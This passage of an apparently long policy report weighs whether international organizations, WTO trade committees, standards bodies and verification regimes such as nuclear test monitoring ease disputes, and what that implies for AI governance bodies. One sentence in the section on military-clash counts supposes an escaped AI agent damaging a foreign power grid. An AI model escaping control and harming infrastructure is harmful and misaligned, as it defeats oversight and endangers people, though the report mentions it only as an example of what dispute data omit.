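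The results fit the argument fairly well. Convergence over a single year was only weakly linked to disputes, but the link was clear over five years and strongest over eight to ten. A one-standard-deviation increase in convergence over eight to ten years was associated with nearly 30% fewer new disputes, even though a higher count of shared memberships was associated with more disputes in the same data.

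Georgia and Russia show that two states can share more organizations while their networks of memberships become less similar. Between 1995 and 2005, the number of organizations they shared rose from 32 to 36. Over the same period, Georgia was joining Western-dominated bodies and leaving or avoiding Russian-led ones, and the similarity between the two countries' networks fell by 47%. They went to war in 2008. Kinne chose this case to illustrate the idea, so it is not an independent test, but the rising count would have been a poor guide to the risk of war.

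Kinne also compared types of organization, and the results differ from those of 2004. Convergence through military organizations had no significant effect. The effect was strongest for structured economic organizations, where a one-standard-deviation increase in convergence over five years was associated with more than 20% fewer disputes. Kinne suggests that military alliances admit only states that members already trust, so joining one reveals little. In this account, moderately demanding organizations are selective enough for membership to reveal something about a state, but open enough to admit states that members do not yet trust.

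States that are already friendly may both share more organizations and fight less, which could explain all of these findings. Kinne replies that selection is "not so much a threat to inference as a direct reflection of the argument", because peaceful states are supposed to separate themselves from aggressive ones by converging in their memberships. That reply works if the aim is to show that membership reveals intentions. It is less helpful to a government deciding whether to invite a rival into a body, because if a hostile state gives up nothing by joining, its membership reveals nothing about its intentions.

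Kinne's additional checks are more persuasive. Convergence was still associated with fewer disputes when he compared each pair of states only with itself in other years, and when he controlled for changes in the two states' alliances and United Nations votes. The result is therefore harder to attribute to a lasting friendship or to an improvement in relations that was already visible in other ways. These checks would not detect an improvement that governments had kept private.

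Lupu and Greenhill (2017), in *The networked peace*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They used an algorithm to divide the network of memberships into clusters, which are groups of states with many direct and indirect links among themselves. Pairs of states that were more deeply embedded in the wider network had fewer conflicts. Once Lupu and Greenhill accounted for shared clusters, there was no longer any sign that the number of shared memberships reduced conflict.

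The network studies are the best statistical evidence that organizations may affect conflict, but they concern a country's whole pattern of memberships. Kinne's measure adds up ties through hundreds of organizations. Joining a new AI body would hardly change that measure, and sending a convincing signal would take years of joining other bodies as well.

### Organizations may shorten fights

An organization that fails to prevent a dispute might still help to end it. Shannon and colleagues examined how long 1,669 militarized disputes lasted, counting each pair of opponents separately. The researchers jointly estimated the chance that a dispute would begin and its likely length, because the pairs of states that fight are not a random sample.

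States that shared more memberships had shorter disputes. An increase from 17 shared organizations to 36, the range covering the middle half of cases, lowered the share of disputes still under way after 100 days by about 5 percentage points. The result also held for disputes in which people died, so minor incidents between friendly states cannot explain it.

The researchers then looked at which organizations were responsible. Disputes were shorter between states that shared more organizations that call for peaceful settlement and can intervene in disputes, such as the African Union and the Organization of American States (OAS). The researchers treated the five security organizations as sources of information about military strength and resolve. States that shared more of these were less likely to begin a dispute, but their disputes were no shorter.

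The 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras shows how intervention can work. El Salvador invaded on 14 July. Four days later, a committee of the Organization of American States (OAS) called for a ceasefire and a withdrawal within 72 hours, and the OAS sent observers. El Salvador's troops did not withdraw, and in some places they advanced. On 29 July, foreign ministers received a draft resolution that would have named El Salvador as the aggressor and imposed sanctions on its coffee exports. El Salvador began withdrawing in early August.

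Unlike the OAS in its dealings with El Salvador, AI bodies have nothing to threaten a state with. They mainly produce information, and organizations in the information group did not shorten disputes. The comparison is loose, though, because that group consists mostly of alliances, and none of them was set up to test a rival's technology. Shannon and colleagues suggest that states learn more about each other's strength by fighting than they could from an organization, and that members are unlikely to give an organization facts they would rather hide. AI laboratories are also unlikely to share such facts.

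Researchers also disagree somewhat about how long conflicts last. In *Procuring Peace after Prolonging War*, Chiba also argues that organizations with a mandate for peaceful settlement help states enforce peace after a conflict, but, as the title indicates, this peace follows a longer war. The two effects could go together because states have more reason to keep fighting for good terms when a settlement is likely to last.

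### Where would the AI bodies fit?

Most of the AI bodies would not appear in these studies, because the standard dataset of intergovernmental organizations includes only those that states created by treaty. Roger and Rowan (2020), in *Analyzing International Organizations*, collected data on 217 informal organizations, which states founded with non-binding agreements. These make up about a third of all organizations in operation.

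Roger and Rowan repeated three well-known studies with the informal organizations included, and this changed the results. None of the three studies was about military conflict, so it remains unknown whether informal bodies affect disputes differently from formal ones. Still, the findings make it risky to assume that what holds for a treaty organization will hold for the Network, which has a mission statement instead of a treaty.

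The 2004 categories are a rough guide to what to expect. Boehmer and colleagues did not consider AI bodies, so the placements below are inferences from each body's rules and powers.

| Body | Closest 2004 category | Reason | In the standard dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Structured | Permanent staff, governing bodies and formal rules | Yes |
| SC 42 | Between minimal and structured | Formal votes, but no executive to carry out policy | No: its members are standards bodies |
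| The Network | Minimal | Joint tests and guidance, with no voting rule or power to compel | No: it has no treaty |
| UN scientific panel | Minimal | Reports on research and does not recommend policy | No: its members are individuals |

None of these bodies looks interventionist in the sense that mattered in the 2004 study, because none has both a security mandate and the means to restrain its members. The new World AI Cooperation Organization may eventually be added to the dataset if its founding agreement counts as a treaty, but its category will depend on the powers it is given.

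If the Network is a minimal organization, the 2004 results give no reason to expect it to reduce military conflict. If its members gave it a proper bureaucracy and binding procedures, it might count as structured, but the expected benefit would still be tiny. Excluding the European Union, the Network has nine member states, which form 36 pairs. At the average rate of 18 disputes per 10,000 dyad-years, those pairs would have one militarized dispute about every 15 years. A 12% reduction would prevent about one every 130 years. The true benefit is probably even smaller, because these states get on better than most.

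A body that included the United States and China would have a much larger risk of disputes to reduce, but it would also bring in the kind of discord that was associated with more disputes in 2004. The average effect for structured organizations is therefore a poor guide to this pair, and no study of averages can show which influence would be stronger.

The categories also leave out features that could matter. Egeberg (2024), in *International organizations, the EU and peace among member states*, describes the findings on organizations and peace among their members as seemingly ambiguous, and argues that researchers have neglected how organizations work internally. In most organizations, delegates speak for their countries, so every disagreement tends to set country against country. The European Union's structure also divides people along other lines, which may stop national camps from hardening.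 In SC 42, national bodies cast the votes. Members of the UN's scientific panel serve in a personal capacity, which is closer to the structure Egeberg describes, but they make no decisions that bind governments.

### What counts of military clashes leave out

These studies would be weak evidence about most AI-related disputes even if they had all agreed, because they count militarized disputes, which don't include sanctions or trade complaints. The counts also leave out accidents. Russett and colleagues included only threats, displays or uses of force that a government had authorized, so an escaped AI agent that damaged a foreign power grid would not count unless a government responded by threatening force.

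Militarized disputes and trade complaints also have different causes. Two countries that trade heavily have more to lose from a war, but they also have more products and rules to argue about. The United States and the European Union spent years in legal disputes over aircraft subsidies without any prospect of war between them. Close trade could therefore reduce militarized disputes while increasing trade complaints, and an organization that promotes trade might do the same.

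Counting formal complaints instead would make joining the WTO appear to increase disputes even if relations had not got worse, because a state outside the WTO cannot bring a case there.

Governments might also replace military threats with sanctions or export controls if an organization gave them more to lose by making threats. This would count as a success in a study of militarized disputes, and it might well be one, but the number of AI-related disputes could stay the same or rise.

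## Do standards bodies and trade committees settle disputes over technical rules?

Governments argue about technical rules far more often than they threaten one another, and the World Trade Organization keeps minutes of many of these arguments. According to Lachmann, its Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT committee) had heard 886 specific trade concerns by late 2025. Studies of military conflict leave out these trade complaints, a growing number of which are about digital products.

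### From a draft rule to a lawsuit

If a planned technical regulation may significantly affect trade and doesn't follow a relevant international standard, the government must notify the WTO while it can still change the text. Other governments should then get at least 60 days to comment through an "enquiry point", an office that answers questions about a country's product rules.

Most comments that WTO members send to each other's enquiry points do not lead to a concern being raised. *Reforming WTO Conflict Management* (Wolfe, 2020) cites research showing that the EU sent 818 such comments between 2005 and 2014 but raised only 161 concerns.

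A government that is still unhappy can put a concern on the committee's agenda. *Addressing Tensions and Avoiding Disputes* (Holzer, 2018) describes this process, drawing on interviews with delegates and on meetings attended in 2017 and 2018. The two sides often talk privately just before a meeting, and sometimes this settles the matter. Otherwise, each side reads out a prepared statement and other members can add their support, but the committee does not rule on who is right.

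A dispute over the fungicide chlorothalonil followed the usual order of events. In December 2018, the EU gave notice that it planned not to renew its approval of the chemical. Six members commented through the EU's enquiry point in February. At the committee's March meeting, three delegations asked questions in writing and seven asked them aloud. The EU later answered in writing, but the issue came up at two more meetings.

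The last step is a formal case at the WTO. The complaining government first requests consultations with the other side. If these fail, it can ask for a panel to judge the case. Either side may appeal the ruling, but the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the case unresolved by appealing.

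### How many concerns become lawsuits?

Horn, Mavroidis and Wijkström (2013), in *In the Shadow of the DSU*, argue that counting only formal disputes understates how much trade conflict the WTO resolves. (The DSU is the WTO's agreement on settling disputes.) They found that the overwhelming majority of concerns raised in the WTO's committees on technical barriers to trade (TBT) and on food safety and animal and plant health never became formal disputes.

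Members rarely report how a concern ended, so the researchers had to infer it. They treated a concern as serious if members raised it at three or more meetings, and presumed it was resolved once it had been off the agenda for a set period. Holzer gives this period as two years, but WTO staff who cite the 2012 working paper give it as 12 months. By this test, about half of the serious TBT concerns were resolved.

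In *The Role of WTO Committees through the Lens of Specific Trade Concerns* (2020), WTO staff members Cassehgari Posada, Ganne and Piermartini examined a larger set of cases, 555 concerns that governments raised in the TBT committee between March 1995 and March 2018. Only 20 of them, or 3.6%, led to formal disputes. The researchers classed 475 of the other 535, or 89%, as resolved because nobody had raised them for at least 24 months.

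Much of the gap between "about half" and 89% probably comes from how the researchers counted concerns. The staff study included those that came up only once or twice, partly because a few of these had led to formal disputes. But many brief concerns are requests for information, which are easy to satisfy. In the staff study, 55% of the "resolved" concerns disappeared in the same year they arose, and 16% of all concerns were only requests for information or more time, not challenges to the rule's legality.

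The staff study's main new finding is that concerns about draft rules led to disputes less often (7 of 289, or 2%) than concerns about rules already adopted (13 of 266, or 5%). This is plausible, since a regulator can probably change a draft more easily. But the numbers are small, and a simple significance test suggests that a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in eight if timing made no difference. Governments that share their drafts early may also be more willing to compromise, which could explain some of the difference.

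Disputes that reached the committee first were harder to settle afterwards. Only 4 of the 22 formal cases that followed a concern raised in the committee ended at the consultation stage, compared with 20 of the 32 that had skipped the committee. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues infer that the committee had already dealt with the easier disagreements. That is plausible, but a government that has defended a rule in public for several years may also find it harder to back down.

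### What it means when a concern disappears

A concern can leave the agenda without being settled. Wolfe suggests that a lobby may lose interest, or that one government may concede something on an unrelated issue. A large country may also find a way round the rule and prefer not to share it. After such a concession or workaround, the dispute is over for the governments concerned, but exporters elsewhere may still face the original barrier.

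Members sometimes stop raising a complaint that has not been resolved. They raised a concern about China's testing of medical devices in 2006, dropped it for six years, and raised it again from 2012 to 2014. A rule that treats a concern as resolved after 24 months without discussion would have counted it as resolved for much of that time. Members also discussed Brazil's ban on flavoured cigarettes at five meetings in 2011 and 2012, then stopped after a Brazilian court suspended the ban. Holzer notes that Brazil's Supreme Court upheld it in February 2018, which made the original complaint relevant again.

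Where governments report results, the success rate is lower than 89%. The WTO's food safety committee asks members to say when a concern is resolved. Lachmann gives the totals in late 2025 as 271 resolved, 76 partly resolved and 272 with no reported result, so governments had confirmed a full settlement in about 44% of cases. The Council for Trade in Goods, which oversees the TBT committee, began collecting similar reports in 2025. In those reports, 28 concerns were fully resolved and 69 partly resolved, together close to half.

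These figures may be too low because governments have little reason to report a private deal, so the true rate for the TBT committee could lie between the two.

Some concerns have led governments to change their rules. Chile proposed warning labels for food high in sugar, salt or fat, and 12 members complained at 11 meetings in a row between 2013 and 2016. Holzer finds that the discussions influenced the labels' final design and gave companies more time to adapt. India changed and repeatedly delayed its certification rules for tyres during 12 years of complaints.

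The committee's effect can be easy to exaggerate, though. Holzer credits it with influencing REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, which committee members discussed at 37 meetings over 14 years. Other research that Lachmann cites found that the resulting amendments were mostly secondary and technical, and that the EU's internal process mattered more than the committee did.

#### Would governments have sued?

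Holzer concludes from the small number of formal disputes that the committee is effective, but this depends on how many there would have been without it. A WTO case costs about $500,000 to start, and legal fees can reach $10 million, so governments might not have sued over most concerns anyway. If they would have sued over only 40 of the 555 concerns without the committee, and they actually sued over 20, then the committee prevented 20 disputes rather than 535.

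In the Council for Trade in Goods, 52 of the 220 concerns raised escalated into disputes, or about 24%, compared with under 4% in the TBT committee. Members tend to bring the council more political complaints, often after a technical committee has failed to satisfy them. The TBT committee's lower rate may therefore have more to do with the kind of complaint it receives than with the chance to discuss it.

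The threat of a lawsuit may also help the committee settle disputes. Wolfe suggests that questions in committee can help a trade official persuade colleagues at home to change a rule, because the questions imply that a formal dispute could follow. If so, the committee's track record depends partly on a court that no longer works properly.

If the committee's effectiveness depends on the Appellate Body, it should have declined after that body stopped hearing appeals. Lachmann reports that members have raised concerns more often since then, and that recent exchanges about digital products have involved less real discussion. But digital rules also became more politically sensitive in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is due to the loss of appeals.

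The committee is less useful to countries that have little power to sue. By the end of 2017, 73 WTO members had never raised a concern. Most of them had never taken part in a formal dispute either, and many settled problems with trading partners through preferential trade agreements.

#### Why some concerns escalate

Holzer examined 15 concerns that became formal disputes and found several reasons why they did. Some involved bans that had strong public support. For example, when Indonesia objected to an American ban on clove cigarettes, it was clear after only two rounds of discussion that the United States would not give way. In other cases the two sides talked seriously and still disagreed. Members spent seven years discussing American rules on country-of-origin labels for meat and other food before Canada and Mexico brought cases.

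The committee was also little help when relations between the two governments were already bad. Russia banned confectionery from one Ukrainian producer, then extended its bans to juice, beer, wallpaper and other products as the political crisis between the countries worsened, and better information about the sweets would not have solved that problem.

In at least one formal dispute, governments had hardly used the committee beforehand. Mexico brought the case, over American "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, eight years after the committee had discussed them superficially. Holzer argues that the United States missed a chance to avoid the case by not using the committee when the issue became more important to Mexico.

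This suggests the committee can help most when a government has written a clumsy rule and doesn't mind changing it, and much less when the rule does exactly what the government wants.

### AI and digital rules in the committee

Lachmann counted 47 TBT concerns about the digital features of products up to summer 2025, 25 of which had begun since 2020. Another 12 arose in other WTO bodies, often about the same rules. None of them had become a formal dispute. Azevedo's earlier count, in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, used a broader keyword search and found 51 TBT concerns by mid-2024.

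All but one of the 47 concerns about digital rules raised in this committee involved China, the EU or the United States. China had to defend its rules 19 times, the EU 16 times and the United States only 3 times, partly because the United States has passed few comprehensive digital laws that others could object to. China raised 14 of the 16 concerns against the EU. The EU and the United States have rarely opposed each other's digital rules in the committee, and they often jointly oppose China's.

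China has also complained about the EU's AI Act. In 2022, while the Act was still a proposal, China raised eight points, including the penalties and the definition of an AI system, which it considered too broad. The EU replied that the definition overlapped with one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries. China later stopped asking for a new definition, although the EU had not narrowed the original much. Lachmann concludes that the EU was willing to explain the Act but not to take advice on it.

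Doubt about whether the TBT agreement covers software did not obstruct the exchange. In earlier digital cases, governments sometimes argued that the complaint fell outside the agreement, as South Korea did in 2003 when other members questioned its standard for wireless internet. Lachmann notes that governments have not used this argument recently, including in the discussion of the AI Act. The committee can therefore discuss AI rules even though the legal question remains open.

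Long-running complaints about Chinese cybersecurity laws show how little such discussions can achieve. Members raised China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times between 2017 and November 2025, and its Encryption Law 27 times. At one meeting in 2018, delegates mostly referred to their statements from the previous meeting.

The committee has had some successes. China told it in 2020 that it had abandoned a rule on the information technology that insurance companies could use. Other members repeatedly called Vietnam's answers about its cybersecurity rules constructive. The WTO's records do not list either concern as resolved, so official statistics miss some progress as well as some failures.

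No government has sued over a digital rule, although the conditions that led to formal cases in the past are often present, including political tension and a government firmly committed to its law. Lachmann suggests that the broken appeals system discourages lawsuits, and that the complaining government may want to keep the option of passing a similar rule. For instance, if the United States won a case against a Chinese cybersecurity law, China could use the ruling to challenge American restrictions on Chinese equipment. The absence of lawsuits therefore doesn't mean that the committee has settled these arguments.

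The disagreements are also spreading to other WTO bodies. China has complained about several countries' restrictions on its 5G suppliers and, in 2026, about the EU's plan for a revised Cybersecurity Act. *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting* (Freight News) lists the proposal among the new concerns at the Council for Trade in Goods. *WTO: China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act* (Kanth, 2026) reports that China also criticized it at the services council in early June. China objected to the EU's plan to identify risky countries using "non-technical risks". A testing method could not settle that complaint, because the EU would be judging the country a product comes from as well as the product itself.

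Even a repeated complaint may have some value. It lets a government show a domestic industry that it is acting, without starting a trade war, and remind the other side that the rule is still not accepted. In such cases the committee contains the dispute but does not end it.

### When each side wants its own standard

Before a common standard can prevent any trade complaints, countries have to agree on one, and this can itself start a dispute.

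Suppose two countries each have a standard for the same technology. Both gain if they use the same one, because their companies can then sell a single product in both markets. But the country whose standard is chosen gains more, since its companies already make compatible products and may own the patents.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A's standard | 3 | 2 |
| Both use B's standard | 2 | 3 |
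| Each uses its own | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. A would prefer its own standard, but it would rather accept B's and get 2 than split the market and get 0, and the same is true of B. Once they have chosen a standard, nobody needs to police it, as with Cihon's network standards. A committee can help simply by giving them a fair way to choose, such as a vote.

Now suppose A has such a large home market that using its own standard alone is worth 2.5 to it. A will refuse B's standard, which is worth only 2. Since B still gets nothing from a split, it accepts A's standard. The two countries end up with a common standard, but it is A's because of the size of A's market, and a vote for B's standard would not have changed the result.

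If both countries have large markets and keeping separate standards is worth 2.5 to each, neither will accept the other's standard. Compensation doesn't help, because a common standard is also worth 5 in total, which leaves no extra gain to share.

A small change in the payoffs would make a deal possible. If a split were worth 2.4 to each country, a common standard would be worth 0.2 more to the two countries combined. The winner could then pay the loser between 0.4 and 0.6, and both would do at least as well as under the split.

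Standards bodies can settle disputes by including technology from both sides. In 2016, the companies writing the 5G standard disagreed about how to correct errors in radio signals. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, backed one method, and Qualcomm, an American chip designer, backed another. The standard uses Huawei's preferred method for control signals and Qualcomm's for data, which gave both companies a reason to support it.

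The American political scientist Stephen Krasner applied this kind of game to international communications in a 1991 article, *Global Communications and National Power*. He argued that governments often agreed that cooperation would benefit everyone but disagreed about who should benefit most, and that power largely decided who did. A powerful state could influence who took part, set the rules or change what the other side would get by refusing. A state with a large home market can do the last of these.

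Krasner still found a role for international organizations. Countries that broadcast on the same radio frequency interfere with each other, so even powerful states needed some cooperation from weaker ones. The weaker states could use this need, and their votes in the ITU, to demand a larger share of frequencies and satellite positions. But countries could broadcast radio programmes across borders or photograph other countries from space without anyone's help, and those that did largely ignored objections.

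AI seems to fall between these cases. Companies benefit if AI systems can exchange data or use the same tools, but a model trained in California still works if China tests its own models differently. The United States and China may therefore be able to tolerate different AI safety standards, at least until an accident in one country harms the other.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that private standards bodies such as ISO and the IEC create winners and losers, even though these bodies describe their work as technical, because companies that use a different standard from the one adopted must pay to switch. They surveyed companies in the United States and Europe and found that European companies often had better information and more influence. They attribute this to Europe's coordinated system of national standards bodies, which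 fits the international system better than America's many competing organizations do.

In their argument, unlike in the simple game, a country with a large market can still lose because it arrived late or sent a divided delegation. Losing this way could create resentment, but it also gives the country a reason to take part more seriously next time instead of leaving.

### WAPI: the vote that didn't end the argument

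A dispute over wireless internet shows the power of a large market and its limits. In 2003, China announced that wireless devices sold in the country would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard, instead of the one used in ordinary Wi-Fi. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with a small group of Chinese companies to get the encryption method, and many feared they would have to reveal their own technology.

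Intel said it would stop shipping its wireless chips to China if the rule took effect. In March 2004, three US cabinet members wrote to the Chinese government to object. China agreed the following month, during high-level trade talks with the United States, to postpone the requirement indefinitely. Ministers settled this part of the dispute without a WTO case or a vote in a standards body.

China then tried to make WAPI an international standard through ISO and the IEC. If it had succeeded, it would have had a much stronger legal case for requiring WAPI at home, because WTO rules require governments to base their regulations on international standards. This is one reason governments fight over votes on international standards even though the standards are voluntary.

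In March 2006, the national standards bodies rejected China's WAPI security standard and approved a rival from IEEE, the engineers' association. The vote produced a clear decision, but China's standards agency accused IEEE of unfair tactics and challenged the result.

The argument had also reached the WTO's committee. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues quote the European Communities (the EU's name at the WTO at the time) complaining about three Chinese notifications on wireless network products. The notifications were dated 31 January 2006, one day before the rules took effect, so other governments had no chance to comment.

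China continued to use ISO and the IEC, and resubmitted WAPI several years later without success. By 2009, Chinese regulators were approving mobile phones with Wi-Fi if the phones also supported WAPI. The dispute faded mainly because manufacturers could put both standards in the same phone, so the split cost them much less than they had feared.

### New IP: which body should decide?

In September 2019, Huawei, two Chinese telecommunications operators and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU start work on "New IP", a new set of basic rules for carrying data across networks. They argued that existing internet protocols would struggle to support future uses such as holographic communication and remote surgery.

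The New IP proposal became controversial partly because its backers took it to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose members are states. The current internet protocols are maintained by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group in which engineers take part as individuals. Critics in Europe and the United States feared that the proposal would give governments more control over the internet, but its supporters presented it as a technical improvement.

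The IETF replied in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet these needs, and warned against duplicating its work. Several Western governments also opposed the proposal. By the end of 2020 it had not won consensus in the ITU's study groups, though Chinese participants later put forward parts of it under other names.

The ITU's procedures prevented a sudden change to the internet that many members opposed. But they also gave the two sides a new place to argue about the old question of how much control governments should have. Each side preferred the body in which it expected to have more influence, which fits Krasner's point about who gets to take part. AI standards raise the same problem because ISO, the IEC, the ITU and IEEE all work on them. A government that loses in one body can try another, and two bodies could adopt conflicting standards.

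### What happened when export rules reached the meeting room

WAPI and New IP were disputes about standards, but a conflict that begins elsewhere can also disrupt a standards body. In May 2019, the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List over national security concerns unrelated to its work on standards. The list restricts the supply of American technology to named foreign organizations. Engineers exchange technical information when they write a standard, and American companies were unsure whether sharing it with Huawei's engineers would count as an illegal export.

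IEEE reacted within two weeks by barring Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. A Chinese computing association suspended cooperation with part of IEEE in protest. IEEE lifted the ban a few days later, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules, but by then the trade restriction had caused a quarrel between two professional organizations that had no part in imposing it.

The uncertainty lasted longer in standards work. Public information was generally exempt from the rules, so meetings that published their documents carried less risk. Some American companies still held back from discussions that included Huawei. This gave Huawei more room to influence the standards, which was the opposite of what the US government wanted.

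The RISC-V Foundation, which maintains an open standard for chip design, announced in 2019 that it would move from the United States to Switzerland because some foreign members were worried about American trade restrictions. The foundation was trying to keep its members together, but the move also put some distance between the standard and the US government.

In June 2020, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that let American companies share certain technology with Huawei, without a licence, to develop standards. The department acted largely to protect American influence, but the rule also let American and Chinese engineers keep working together during a serious dispute between their governments. This was possible because both governments thought they would lose by staying away from standards work.

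The 2020 rule did not lift the other restrictions on Huawei, and there is no sign that the cooperation made the US government more willing to lift them. The rule also covered only Huawei and its affiliates. The US government had added two Chinese AI companies, SenseTime and iFlytek, to the Entity List in October 2019, but American companies did not get a similar exception for dealing with them until September 2022.

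## Have technical bodies lowered tension between military rivals?

The disputes over tyres, food labels and wireless chips never came close to war, but military rivals have shared technical arrangements too. Five of these have records long enough to judge: nuclear test detection, rules for warships that meet at sea, nuclear inspections in Iran, chemical weapons inspections in Syria, and civil aviation. Because these are well-known cases rather than a random sample, they are better evidence of how technical work affects a dispute than of how often it helps.

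Nuclear testing is the closest comparison with AI, because experts had to agree on how to measure something a government might want to hide. They have argued about these measurements since 1958.

### Geneva, 1958–59

In the 1950s the United States wanted a working inspection system before it signed any arms control agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear weapons first. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how both sides came to see a ban on nuclear tests as a manageable first step. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev initially rejected American proposals for technical talks because he thought they were a delaying tactic and that experts could not solve a political problem. President Eisenhower refused to hold political talks without technical ones, and Khrushchev gave way in May 1958.

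Scientists from eight countries, four from each bloc, met in Geneva that July and August. They found that tests in the air or the sea would be fairly easy to detect. Underground tests were harder, because distant instruments pick up a deep explosion only as a seismic wave, much like that of a small earthquake. The scientists had data from just one underground test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons, about a ninth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. After 30 sessions, they still agreed that a workable detection system could be built.

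*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a British plan for 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. The posts would have identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have visited the sites of the rest. At this stage, Soviet experts expected about 20 doubtful events a year, while American experts expected about 100.

Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October 1958. That month the United States finished a series of tests, seven of them underground, and American seismologists concluded that small explosions would be much harder to detect than the Geneva experts had thought. James Fisk, the physicist who led the American scientists, told US officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from the single earlier test. But he warned that further tests could raise or lower the estimates, according to the State Department's *Memorandum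 of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When American, Soviet and British scientists finally met to discuss it in November 1959, they quarrelled over whether an American seismograph was good enough, which readings to leave out, and even how to define the magnitude of an explosion. Much of this came down to the formula that relates an explosion's yield (*Y*, in kilotons) to the magnitude of its seismic signal (*M*). The Americans proposed

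*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

and the Soviet scientists, who left out the smaller explosions and recalculated some magnitudes, proposed

*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons but not for small bombs. A 1-kiloton explosion would have a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. The difference matters because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year would be stronger than a 1-kiloton test. The Americans now estimated 25,000 and the Soviet scientists 3,000, so by the American estimate such a test would have to be distinguished from about eight times as many earthquakes as by the Soviet one.

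The Americans also presented a theory that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would make almost no difference, or might even strengthen the signal. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who strongly supported a test ban, defended the cavity theory alongside Albert Latter, who opposed a ban.

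Barth found no sign in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the Americans' instructions did not tell them to look for disagreements. Yet the data were uncertain enough for honest people to read them in two ways, and every scientist read them in the way that suited his government. AI institutes in two rival states could easily do the same with an ambiguous test result.

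In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The 1958 conference may have helped by showing where detection was easy. Barth gives more credit to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which pushed both sides to pursue arms control seriously.

The American scientists' caution also looks excessive in retrospect. Nobody built the 1958 system, but Console compares it with later networks and concludes that it could probably have monitored events down to magnitude 3, which is weaker than a 1-kiloton explosion by either formula. It might still have failed to detect a test in a cavity.

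### Twenty years of preparation

An expert meeting in 1973 convinced two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members were mostly seismologists from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries. A later progress report to the conference, published by the United Nations, lists contributions from American, Soviet, Chinese, Indian, Pakistani and Iranian experts, among others.

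The group's task was to design a monitoring network, not to negotiate a treaty. Its design called for two kinds of data. Each station would routinely send a short summary of every signal it picked up, such as the arrival time and strength, and would supply the full recording when another country asked for it. The group tried this out in three large trials:

- In 1984, stations exchanged the summaries, mostly over the communications network of the world's weather services.
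- In 1991, they also exchanged full recordings over faster links, and experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area analysed the data.
- From 1995 to 2000, more than 50 countries took part in a trial with a single prototype centre in Virginia, which catalogued 99,212 events. The centre then passed its software to the treaty organization in Vienna.

The group kept working when relations were bad, and met in February 1980, about seven weeks after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) calls it the only continuing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War, and credits it with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when there was little or no political interest in one. Its research agenda was not tied to any negotiations, which probably helped it survive but also meant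 that for most of its life it had no visible effect on the superpowers' rivalry.

The conference in Geneva did not start negotiating a comprehensive ban until 1994, more than 17 years after it set up the group. Negotiators then had a tested design for the seismic network, and they finished the treaty in under three years. Political conditions were also very different by then. The Cold War was over, Russia and the United States had stopped testing, and in 1995 governments promised a test ban as part of the deal that made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. Some kind of treaty would probably have followed without the seismologists, but it would have taken longer, and opponents would have had a stronger case that nobody knew how to check compliance.

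### Measuring each other's explosions

While the expert group was designing its network, the superpowers were arguing about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had signed in 1974. The treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the US defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits, but the highest one interfered least with American weapons development.

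The US government later accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The dispute was largely about how rock affects seismic waves. American scientists had based their formula for estimating yield mainly on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of a seismic wave. Waves from the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lost less energy on the way, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size. The United States had discovered the problem through a 1965 test in Alaska, when the Nevada formula put the yield of an 80-kiloton bomb at 300 kilotons.

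Even with the best available correction, a few Soviet tests appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. But van der Vink and Paine point out that the excess was within the error expected if every test had complied.

The treaty required each country to tell the other the true yields of two tests for each geologically distinct testing area, so that both could correct their formulas. However, this exchange was due only after ratification, and some US senators did not want to ratify the treaty until they had more confidence in the measurements. The data that might have ended the argument therefore stayed secret until June 1988.

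The Soviet government, now under Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985. It offered to make the halt permanent if the United States also stopped, but the United States declined. In October 1985 a Soviet physicist told an American colleague that Moscow would let foreign scientists set up seismometers around its main test site. Cochran, who was already promoting a joint project of this kind for an American environmental group, calls Moscow's willingness to admit the scientists an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy.

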